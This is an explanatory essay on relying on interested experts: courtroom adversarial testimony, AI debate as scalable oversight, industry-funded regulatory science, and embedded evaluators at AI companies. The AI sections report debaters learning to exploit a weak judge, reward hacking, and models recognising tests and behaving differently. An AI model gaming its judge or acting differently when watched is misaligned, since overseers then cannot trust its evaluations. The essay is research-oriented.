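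The best argument for setting experts against each other is that recognizing an error someone has pointed out often takes much less expertise than finding it. In 1999 Sally Clark stood trial in England for murdering her two baby sons. A paediatrician, Roy Meadow, told the jury that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. He had squared an estimate of 1 in 8,543 for a single death. Squaring is correct only if the two deaths are independent, but brothers share genes and a home, so a second death may be more likely after a first. Most jurors could follow a statistician who explained this mistake, though few would find it unaided.

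An opposing expert also has months to look for such mistakes and a client who pays for the search. A witness who expects a competent opponent may drop the weakest claims before trial. Experiments on jurors would not detect this benefit, if it exists.

### When competition brings out the truth

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts worked out when setting experts against each other should succeed. In their model, the parties know the facts and may withhold them, but the decision-maker can check anything they disclose, so nobody can lie successfully.

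A shrewd decision-maker may need only one such party. Suppose a used car's condition is scored from 1 to 10, and the seller can prove the true score. The seller of a 10 will prove it. A buyer who hears nothing then assumes the car is a 9 at most, so the seller of a 9 will want to prove that, and so on down the scale. But this works only if the buyer knows what the seller could have proved. An official who does not know which studies a company has run can conclude very little from its silence.

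Opposed interests can make up for this. Suppose the evidence supports damages of $40,000. If the judge is leaning towards $60,000, the defendant gains by producing the evidence, and if she is leaning towards $20,000, the claimant does. She can be naive about both of them and still reach the right figure, as long as, whenever she is about to make a mistake, somebody prefers the correct decision and can prove it is correct.

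Two manufacturers fighting over a patent may both prefer not to mention that the product is dangerous. A party may also be too poor to find the evidence, like the criminal defendants in Risinger's survey. The hardest condition to meet is that the judge can verify what is disclosed. In the model, a disclosed fact settles the point, but an expert's disclosure is usually another claim the judge cannot verify. Competition between experts should therefore help only as far as they can reduce their disagreement to something a non-expert can check herself.

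### What opposing experts do to jurors

The psychologists Lora Levett and Margaret Kovera gave mock jurors a written trial transcript in which a defence expert relied on either sound or flawed research. Some jurors read only that expert's testimony, while others also read testimony from a prosecution expert who either disagreed in general terms or addressed the methods behind the research. Guilty verdicts rose when the prosecution called an expert, whatever the quality of the defence expert's research and whether or not the prosecution's expert discussed it. Jurors discounted both the sound and the flawed research, although the Supreme Court had assumed that opposing experts would lead them to discount the flawed research more.

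Levett (2005), in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, found the same general scepticism in three more studies, including one about a sexual harassment trial and one about a murder trial. Her attempts to improve the procedure gave no clear result. Kovera, in *Expert Evidence*, traces the scepticism to two mental shortcuts. Jurors who see rival experts infer that the witnesses are hired guns and that scientists in the field disagree.

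Both inferences are defensible. A juror who cannot tell which of two experts is wrong has some reason to trust both less, but this hurts the side with better evidence. A party facing a sound study can cancel much of its effect by paying an expert to dispute it. Tobacco companies did much the same outside court for decades.

CSAFE's *Battling to a Draw* (2025), from a forensic-statistics centre at Iowa State University, summarises an experiment that shows how large the effect can be. Gregory Mitchell and Brandon Garrett gave 1,716 people a mock robbery trial. Without fingerprint evidence, 24% voted to convict, and with a prosecution fingerprint expert 76% did. The researchers then added one of three defence experts:

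| Fingerprint testimony | Voted to convict |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| Prosecution expert only | 76% |
| Defence expert calls fingerprint analysis subjective | 58% |
| Defence expert finds this print inconclusive | 38% |
| Defence expert says the print is not the defendant's | 32% |

A general warning about the method removed about a third of the prosecution expert's effect, while flat contradiction removed more than four fifths. The researchers did not vary whether the prosecution's expert was right, so the figures measure how much a rebuttal swayed jurors, not whether it was accurate. But the general warning, which is the kind of criticism a scientist might make of the method, swayed jurors least.

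The jurors' values also affected their estimates of guilt. After an expert called the print inconclusive, jurors who thought wrongful acquittals were worse than wrongful convictions put the probability that the defendant was the robber at 69%, while jurors with the opposite view put it at 55%. Which error a juror thinks is worse should affect how sure she needs to be before she convicts, but it isn't evidence of who committed the robbery.

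Cross-examination has a mixed record. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, Kovera reviewed the experiments. A well-informed cross-examination helped mock jurors notice that a study had no control group, but not that a measure failed to capture what it was supposed to. It also didn't help in the second part of Chorn and Kovera's 2019 study, where the expert admitted under questioning that her expectations might have biased her test, according to Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors*.

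Other experiments were more encouraging. Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, gave mock jurors two opposing experts, one with strong research and one with weak. Everyone heard a cross-examination about credentials and similar matters. Half also heard one that exposed the flaws in the weaker expert's research, and they were more likely to side with the stronger expert. When the juries deliberated, however, talk about the experts' credentials helped the jurors who were already right to persuade the rest. The Fahs-Beck Fund's *Mock jurors' judgments about opposing scientific experts* (2021) describes a smaller trial simulation, with 55 students, in which cross-examination worked by lowering opinions of the poor expert and did not change opinions of the good one.

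In *Juror appraisals of forensic evidence*, Crozier, Kukucka and Garrett told 1,420 participants how a forensic examiner had scored on blind proficiency tests, in which examiners do not know that a sample is a test. When the scores were poor, cross-examination reduced guilty votes and ratings of the examiner. Jurors can understand a poor score without forensic training. In *How Cross-Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors' Evaluations*, Thompson and Scurich (2019) had a bite-mark expert answer questions about subjective judgement and about case details he should not have known, and jurors at a county courthouse found him less credible. That was a reasonable reaction to bite-mark testimony, but the same questions might equally reduce the credibility of an expert whose method works.

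Most of these results are consistent with the condition that jurors must be able to do the checking themselves. People who have heard of control groups can see that one is missing, but a lawyer doesn't have enough time to explain why a test is biased. In one experiment that Kovera reviewed, an opposing expert did get jurors to distinguish good research from bad. The expert used a visual demonstration to explain each flaw and why it undermined the conclusion.

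### Court-appointed experts and experts who testify together

If jurors distrust experts because the parties pay them, a judge might appoint one who works for neither side. Brekke, Enko and colleagues (1991), in *Of Juries and Court-Appointed Experts*, tested this with 686 registered voters who watched a videotaped re-enactment of a rape trial, and found that they gave the expert no more weight when the testimony was non-adversarial. A judge may value neutrality more, as the judge in the breast implant litigation did when he appointed his panel. But appointing a neutral expert also removes the person who has a reason to attack the field's shared assumptions. A bite-mark examiner appointed by a court in 1990, for example, would probably have endorsed bite-mark identification.

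Courts can instead keep both experts and change how they testify. In concurrent testimony, or "hot-tubbing", the experts typically meet beforehand and write down where they agree and why they differ. They then give evidence side by side and may question each other. The Civil Jury Project's *Back to Back Experts Fact Sheet* (2016) notes that the practice is common in Australia, though not in jury trials, and rare in the United States.

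The joint statement is probably the most useful part, since it can reduce two long reports to a dispute about one assumption. But it does not make the experts neutral. Perillo, Perillo and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the waters*, found that experts kept favouring the side they started with, whether they testified together or in the ordinary way. Their reports did not differ between the two formats, and their testimony differed very little. Experts who have already taken a side and written a report may find it hard to change their minds in the witness box.

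### How AI debate works

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed a version of the adversarial trial for AI systems. They wanted people to be able to train systems that know more than their trainers do.

In AI debate, a person asks two copies of an AI system a question, and each copy commits to an answer. The copies then take turns making short statements that both can read. After a fixed number of turns, the judge picks a winner. In one example about where to go on holiday, one debater recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. During training, the winner is rewarded at the loser's expense, so each copy learns to say whatever will make this judge choose it.

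Training an AI to win debates would be alarming if lies were as easy to defend as truths. Irving and colleagues base their case for debate on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Suppose a debater supports a false answer with ten claims, supports each of those with ten more, and continues for six levels. The argument then ends in a million basic claims, far more than a judge could read. But if the steps follow from one another and the answer is false, at least one of the first ten claims must also be false. The opponent names a false claim, and the debater has to defend it with its ten supporting claims, at least one of which must be false too. After the opponent has named a false claim at each of the six levels, the dispute is about a single basic claim that the judge can check.

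In complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems need, a judge who can do only a modest amount of computation could settle any question in a class called PSPACE if two debaters played perfectly. With a written proof from a single adviser, the same judge could settle only questions in a class called NP, which most computer scientists believe is much smaller.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. It named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% of the time when two debaters arguing for different digits chose them. The debaters could choose which pixels to show but could not alter them, and Milgrom and Roberts made the same assumption about their interested parties. The experiment therefore shows that debate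 can work when the judge can check each disclosure, but it did not test debate when the judge cannot.

The claim about lying also assumes that the honest debater can find the false step. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with human debaters at OpenAI, described in *Debate Update* (2020) how this assumption can fail. An expert might, for example, reconstruct the contamination at Camp Lejeune from 10,000 estimates of pumping rates, soil and pipe flows, one of which is wrong. His opponent knows from other evidence that the conclusion is false, but not which estimate is wrong. If she challenges one at random, she has 1 chance in 10,000 of being right. She can tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound reconstruction. The judge would have to either accept this complaint and reject every long argument, or ignore it and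 accept any falsehood that was complicated enough.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras tried to fix this problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater splits a claim into parts, and the other estimates the probability that each part is true. The first debater then picks a part whose probability it considers wrong, and they repeat the process on that part. The second debater only has to give probabilities that its opponent cannot show to be wrong, and no longer has to locate the flaw. The guarantee holds only if tiny changes in those probabilities would not change the conclusion, a condition that may exclude many arguments about, say, the history of a water supply.

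### Experiments with human and AI judges

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and responds to the judge's questions. In most of these studies the experimenter assigns the consultant its answer, so half the time it defends the wrong one.

Early tests used reading-comprehension questions about a story that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Julian Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% after consultancy. Akbir Khan and colleagues had AI systems debate in 2024 and reported that human judges were right 88% of the time. Both teams let debaters quote the story and marked the genuine quotations, so the judges again had some evidence they could trust. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges later that year on tasks where nothing was hidden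 from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

Later experiments came closer to the situation of jurors, who may already hold opinions when they come to court. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half of whom were sceptical of it. They judged whether specific claims about the disease were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Each person gave an initial answer, then questioned either two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o that argued opposite sides over three rounds, or a single copy. All the copies could cite reference sources.

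Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancy sessions. When a lone consultant contradicted a judge's initial answer, the judge switched to the consultant's answer 75% of the time if the initial answer was wrong and 51% of the time if it was right.

Debate seems to have helped mainly by making people harder to mislead. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions, but in only 8.6% of debates. Subtracting these figures from the share of sessions in which judges changed their answers shows that they switched from a wrong answer to a right one in about 15% of sessions under both procedures.

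Judges were also less overconfident after a debate than after a consultancy, in which they talked to a single adviser. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between stated confidence and the truth, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy (lower is better). Somebody who said "50%" every time would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, in which 507 people each took part in a single session. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, and wrote pairs of specific statements about each, one true and one false. About half the participants started with a mistaken general belief. For example, someone who believed that supersonic passenger aircraft had never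 existed might accept a false statement about American policy towards them in the 1970s. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposing statements in three turns of up to 100 words each.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate. It showed no real change after consultancy, going from 51.3% to 48.8%, although participants became more confident. The rise after debate is larger than the one Rahman and colleagues found, but the debate group started below chance, so guessing alone would have raised its accuracy to 50%. With about a hundred people in each condition, 57.6% is not clearly better than chance.

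Combining judges' votes improved accuracy more. When Carro and colleagues counted the independent votes of small groups and gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards added nothing. Judges who reported at least 75 out of 100 confidence after the debate were right 74% of the time, so an institution could act on those verdicts and review the others.

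The same debates helped AI judges much less. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance, and Google's small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the larger models could already answer many of the questions correctly, so a debate could add little and could still mislead them. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when it supplies information the judge lacks. Rahman and colleagues had been more optimistic about AI judges. In their study, models told to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

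### Debate as a training signal

Irving and colleagues intended debate as a way to train models, and in training an AI judge may have to mark millions of answers. Each wrong answer the judge approves trains the model to produce more like it.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measures how often a weaker model correctly grades a stronger model's answers to programming problems and visual logic puzzles with known solutions. The strong model proposed a solution, a critic said whether it agreed and why, and the weaker model gave the verdict. In the comparison condition there was no critic, but the strong model still defended an answer it had chosen itself. This is a fairer comparison than ordering the model to defend a wrong answer.

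The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models. In those pairs, the judge's score for telling right answers from wrong ones rose by 7 to 16 points, mostly because it approved fewer wrong answers. The critics in these pairs were better than the judges at spotting mistakes, and the judges checked what the critics said. For example, a critic might supply an input that made a program fail, and the judge could work through it. In the other two pairs, the critics were no better than the judges at spotting mistakes, and the judges did less checking of their own once a critic had responded, treating its disagreement as testimony to summarise. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the results of the jury experiments also seem to depend on whether jurors check an expert's criticism or treat it as more testimony.

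Rebuttals made no measurable difference. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, so an institution might get most of the value of a debate from one independent critique, at lower cost.

Other teams have trained models on the outcomes of debates. Carro and colleagues report that Kenton and colleagues (2026) produced the first evidence that such training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary training on an AI judge's marks. Reward hacking is when a model earns high marks without doing what its trainers wanted. Wells and colleagues (2026) found that training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Trial lawyers learn to do this with juries too, but a model in training can have far more debates than the few hundred trials in a lawyer's career.

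*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the contest with a joint search. Two AI consultants who disagree look for the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends. After each exchange, either may adopt the other's answer. If they agree, the judge normally accepts the result. Otherwise, she considers the crux and decides between their answers. Australian courts ask for something similar from experts who write a joint statement.

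The judge's expected accuracy is then roughly *T* + *qD*, where *T* is the share of disputes in which the consultants agree on the right answer, *D* is the share in which they still disagree, and *q* is the judge's chance of choosing correctly between them. In a debate, neither side is allowed to concede, so the judge's accuracy is *q*. Suppose the judge can only guess, so *q* is one half, and that out of 100 disputes the consultants settle 50 correctly, settle 10 wrongly and leave 40 open. She gets 50 + 20 = 70 right, compared with 50 after a debate. On difficult expert-level questions, weaker AI judges scored 62.1% with this procedure and 49.2% with debate.

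Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants are honestly trying to find the answer. A court could not assume this of paid witnesses, and with an AI system, the judge is partly trying to find out whether the assumption holds. Consultants who share a mistake may also agree on it, leaving nobody to object.

### Why jurors grew sceptical and debate judges gained

Facing an opponent made jurors doubt good and bad experts alike, but it made the judges of AI debates somewhat more accurate. These results seem contradictory partly because the experiments measured different things. A juror who distrusts both experts can rely on the other evidence and on the rule that the prosecution must prove its case. A judge in an AI debate has to choose one of two answers, so if she distrusts both debaters, she will usually keep the answer she started with.

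That may even count as a success when the lone adviser is wrong half the time, as the experimenters arranged, because a judge who becomes harder to persuade will then make fewer mistakes. This happened to the mainstream judges in the study by Rahman and colleagues. If the adviser were right 95% of the time, the same resistance would do harm. The jurors who discounted a sound study because somebody had disagreed with it were in roughly that position. Scepticism cannot explain every improvement, because the people Carro and colleagues tested began with more wrong answers than right ones and still improved.

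Jurors also had to grasp why a biased test or a badly chosen measure undermines a conclusion, which psychology students take a term to learn. The debates were instead about facts, such as whether an aircraft had ever flown passengers, and a specific, coherent account can help a reader judge those even without checking anything. The debaters were also copies of one model, with equal skill and no fee, so their disagreement gave a judge little reason to suspect that either had been paid for its opinion or that experts in the field were divided. However, because they were copies, both might lack the same piece of knowledge. If an AI company sent its own system to argue against a regulator's, judges would again have reason to be suspicious, and the two sides would again have unequal resources.

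Jurors may also have a harder task than debate judges because they can seldom ask questions. This probably matters less than it seems, since participants in Carro and colleagues' debate condition only read a transcript and still benefited.

A more serious difference is that the experimenters guaranteed that one of the two answers was true, whereas two advisers in a government office may both be wrong. Neither Rahman and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues let their judges reject both sides. If they had, some of the judges who picked the better debater might have believed neither, as Levett and Kovera's jurors did.

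## Making the source prove its case: how regulators rely on industry science

A regulator can deal with a company that keeps quiet about unfavourable studies by ordering it to register every study in advance and by keeping the product off the market until the results are in.

The main argument for this approach is that a regulator can know much less than the sponsor and still decide well, as long as it can make bad products unprofitable to submit. Aleksey Tetenov (2016) worked out the economics in *An Economic Theory of Statistical Testing*. Suppose a company knows that its drug is useless and the regulator does not. A trial costs $50 million, approval would be worth $1 billion, and a useless drug has 1 chance in 40 of passing by luck. The trial would bring in $25 million on average, half its cost, so the company drops the drug. A company that knows its drug works will pay for the trial.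 The regulator therefore learns something from a sponsor's willingness to run the trial, before anyone looks at the data. However, a more valuable drug needs a harder test. If approval were worth $10 billion, 1 chance in 40 would be worth $250 million, and a company with a useless drug would run the trial.

The argument fails if the company can secretly repeat the trial until it succeeds by chance, leave out bad results or make up the numbers. So a regulator that puts the burden of proof on the company also needs to set study designs in advance, see the raw data, inspect laboratories and clinics, and punish lies.

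### How a drug application works

Before 1962, an American company could sell a new drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not objected within a set time. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, while in other countries the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Congress then changed the law, so a company must now wait for approval and supply "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that its drug works.

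A drug company first sends the FDA its animal results and its plan for testing the drug on people, and the FDA has 30 days to block the trial. Before the largest trials, the company usually meets FDA officials to discuss which patients will take part, what the drug will be compared with and which result will count as success. The company can ignore their advice, but it may then spend years on a trial that the FDA won't accept.

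Fixing these choices in advance matters because a useless drug can pass a trial by luck. The FDA has traditionally wanted two successful trials. If a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing each, it has a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing both. But if the company could run ten trials and submit only the best two, the drug's chance would rise to about 1 in 40. The company could also improve the odds within a single trial by measuring ten outcomes and reporting only the best.

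Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) reviewed large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 did. Better standard treatments may explain part of the drop, since they are harder for a new drug to improve on.

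After the trials, the sponsor submits the results for each patient, and FDA statisticians rerun the analysis. Doctors and the FDA both rely on drug companies for trial results, but the FDA can demand all of them, including those that are never published. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner et al., 2008) shows how much difference this access makes. The FDA had records of 74 trials and judged 38 of them positive. Journals published 37 of those 38. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were presented as positive. A doctor who read the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, while the FDA's figure was 51%.

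Inspectors also visit the clinics. In a trial of the antibiotic Ketek with about 24,000 patients, they visited the Alabama doctor who had enrolled the most, more than 400, and found fraud for which she went to prison. *The FDA and the Case of Ketek* (2007), by David Ross, who had reviewed the drug for the FDA, describes how managers nevertheless presented the trial to outside advisers without mentioning the problems. The agency approved the drug in 2004, relying partly on reports of its use abroad, and withdrew two of its three approved uses in 2007 after patients had suffered liver failure.

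A high burden of proof also keeps good drugs from patients. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat (2019) weighed the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, they calculated that the FDA should accept roughly a one in four chance of approving a useless drug, instead of the usual one in 40. For milder diseases with good existing treatments, the usual one-in-40 limit could be too lenient.

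### Industrial Bio-Test and the laboratory rules

None of this helps if the regulator receives invented numbers. In the early 1970s, Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, in Illinois, was the largest private testing laboratory in the United States. It ran about 22,000 toxicology studies for scores of companies, 35% to 40% of all tests by private laboratories in the country.

Its largest customer was Monsanto, which hired it in 1969 to feed rats PCBs, the class of chemicals that Robert Joiner later blamed for his cancer. Philip Smith, an assistant toxicologist, testified that wild rats got into the rooms and chewed the feet of the caged ones. Dead rats decomposed until nobody could examine their tissues, and staff replaced dead animals with live ones without recording it. When nobody had weighed the animals, Smith said, his superior Paul Wright made up weights "out of his head". Wright had come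 from Monsanto and later returned. When a draft report described one PCB product as "slightly tumorigenic", a Monsanto manager asked to change this to "does not appear to be carcinogenic", and the laboratory's president made the change.

The FDA noticed inconsistent data in one of the laboratory's studies in 1976 and began to look at the others. In 1983 a jury convicted Wright and two colleagues of fraud over tests of an antibacterial ingredient in soap. The laboratory's president had told Monsanto in 1977 that he guessed the work amounted to fraud. Monsanto gave Wright three pay rises between then and his conviction, and spent $1.4 million on his defence. Regulators had required proof of safety, but they usually saw only a report.

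The FDA responded with Good Laboratory Practice rules, which took effect in 1979. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and other countries adopted similar rules. A laboratory must write a protocol before a study begins and put one scientist in charge. Staff must sign and date each observation when they make it, and any correction must leave the original entry legible. A quality assurance unit, whose members do not work on the study, monitors it and checks the final report against the records. The laboratory must keep the raw data and tissue samples for inspectors.

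An inspector can therefore take a figure from the report, such as the average weight of the male rats in week 60, and trace it to the sheet where a technician recorded each rat's weight. This would have made the data Wright invented much harder to hide. It might not have prevented the change from "slightly tumorigenic", because a sponsor can still comment on a draft and the scientist in charge can still agree to change it.

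The rules also allow a company to design a study that is unlikely to find harm. Frederick vom Saal and Claude Hughes (2005) counted studies of low doses of bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics that mimics the hormone oestrogen. Of the 104 government-funded studies, 94 found significant effects, but none of the 11 industry-funded studies did. Some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that responds only weakly to oestrogen, a flaw that perfect record-keeping would not correct. John Peterson Myers and colleagues complained in 2009 that regulators were giving a few studies of this kind too much weight because the studies had followed the laboratory rules. The academic studies also had faults, such as using few animals, and a large government study under the same rules later found few clear effects.

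### The glyphosate review

Most people who rely on industry science cannot demand raw data. They read reviews, in which supposedly independent scientists sum up the research. In 2000, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published a review of glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup, and concluded that in normal use it posed no health risk to people. The review became one of the most cited papers on the subject.

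Emails released in lawsuits in 2017 suggested that Monsanto employees had written much of the 2000 review. In 2015 William Heydens, a Monsanto scientist, had proposed that the company draft another paper and that outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". He added that the company had handled the 2000 review that way. Monsanto denied ghostwriting and pointed out that the review thanked the company's scientists for their help.

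The journal's co-editor-in-chief, Martin van den Berg, retracted the review in late 2025. He cited likely hidden authorship, possible undisclosed payments, and conclusions about cancer that relied on Monsanto's unpublished studies and left out others. In July 2026, 66 toxicologists and other specialists asked for a reversal. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues argue in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* that van den Berg identified no fraud or scientific flaw. They say that Williams, Kroes and Munro had disclosed their lack of access to other companies' studies, and that regulators who later saw all the data reached similar conclusions. They call the retraction censorship. Many of the signatories are or were university professors, one is retired from the EPA, five list an affiliation with the consulting firm Exponent, and two list one with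 Dow Chemical.

Borgert and colleagues have a good point about the science, since a ghostwritten paper can be correct. But readers without access to the data relied on the authors' independence. If they had known that Monsanto had drafted the paper, they would have treated it as Monsanto's own statement, which was already available.

The later reviews are also less independent of industry than they sound, because companies paid for much of the data. The EPA considers glyphosate unlikely to cause cancer, while the World Health Organization's cancer agency calls it a probable carcinogen. Charles Benbrook (2019) compared the studies of genetic damage that each agency used. The EPA relied mostly on unpublished company studies, 99% of which found no damage, and the cancer agency relied mostly on published studies, about 70% of which found damage. Benbrook has been a paid expert for people suing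 Monsanto, and the published studies more often tested weedkillers containing ingredients besides glyphosate, so funding may not explain the whole gap.

For drugs and medical devices, the best pooled estimate of the effect of funding is much smaller than that. The Cochrane review *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 papers comparing company-funded studies with others. Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. At that rate, if 50% of the other studies reported favourable results, about 64% of company-funded ones would. Company-funded studies scored no worse on the usual quality checklists, so a regulator would not have caught the difference by grading their methods.

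Company-sponsored trials may report better results because companies back better drugs. In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, Tamar Oostrom (2024) accounted for this by comparing psychiatric trials that tested the same drugs against each other but had different sponsors. A drug looked more effective when its own manufacturer paid for the trial, and she attributed much of the gap to results that companies did not publish. A regulator can remove that part of the bias by insisting on seeing every registered trial, which journal readers can't do.

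### Letting the maker do the checking: the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) goes further and lets Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft on its behalf. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion to do all this work itself. Boeing's engineers also know its aircraft best, and American air travel had become extremely safe under the arrangement.

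The FAA had handed Boeing 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX by late 2016, according to the Department of Transportation's inspector general. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated it was pointing too high, and a single faulty sensor could set it off. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move part of the tail at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but the safety analysis it had given the FAA still contained the smaller figure. MCAS forced down a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

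The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. The FAA still had the legal power to demand the data, but it had delegated so much of the work to Boeing that it did not know what to ask for. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the Boeing staff who did this work for the FAA reported undue pressure.

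In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each Boeing employee who acts on the agency's behalf, and it set penalties for managers who pressure those employees. Boeing must also disclose safety-critical systems, and the FAA must review new critical features itself before delegating work on them. For several years the FAA inspected every new 737 MAX itself before delivery. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing do these inspections again in alternate weeks.

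Punishment has been weaker. Prosecutors charged Boeing in 2021 with conspiring to defraud the FAA, and the company agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to compensate airlines. The government later accused Boeing of breaking that agreement but then made a new one, and a judge dismissed the charge in November 2025.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI developers do most of the checking of their own models too, although no regulator delegated it to them. A developer tests a model, publishes the results and decides whether to release the model. Outside organisations also run tests, and OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* says these "supplement" the company's own.

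Apollo Research tests whether AI models deceive or undermine the people in charge of them. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why a test just before release may come too late. By then, the company may have used the model internally for a long time, and the danger may depend on how well the company monitors it. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars did during emissions tests. Apollo argues that outside testers need the same access as employees.

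In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised such access, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon did the same. Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says each company plans to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and concedes that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report. In October Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, laptops, office space and access similar to that of its own risk teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should be financially independent of the company they assess. That will be harder for Accenture than for METR, which does not accept payment from Anthropic.

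Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require METR to remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported.

In its first large assessment under such terms, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked for 11 weeks, with free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the scores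 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The access revealed a less certain private version, which Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and although the company thought this more likely too high than too low, it considered a figure above two plausible. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic had published nothing false, but as with the antidepressant trials, the summary was more reassuring than the evidence behind it, and only someone with access could have noticed.

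The public still cannot check METR's conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR had the right to say so, which at least lets readers discount the findings accordingly. In its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered an exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR was able to state that no redaction mattered to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted.

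Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would disqualify many such people from an audit. He also considers METR too small and objects that Anthropic can take back any authority it has granted. This last objection is the hardest to answer. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, and the examiners can compare the bank's forecasts with its later losses.

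OpenAI's arrangements, announced in November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are narrower. They involve METR, Apollo and two other organisations, Transluce and Goodfire:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It sets its own priorities within that run.
- Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, as it announced in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine, among other things, whether training encourages models to undermine human control.
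- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour.
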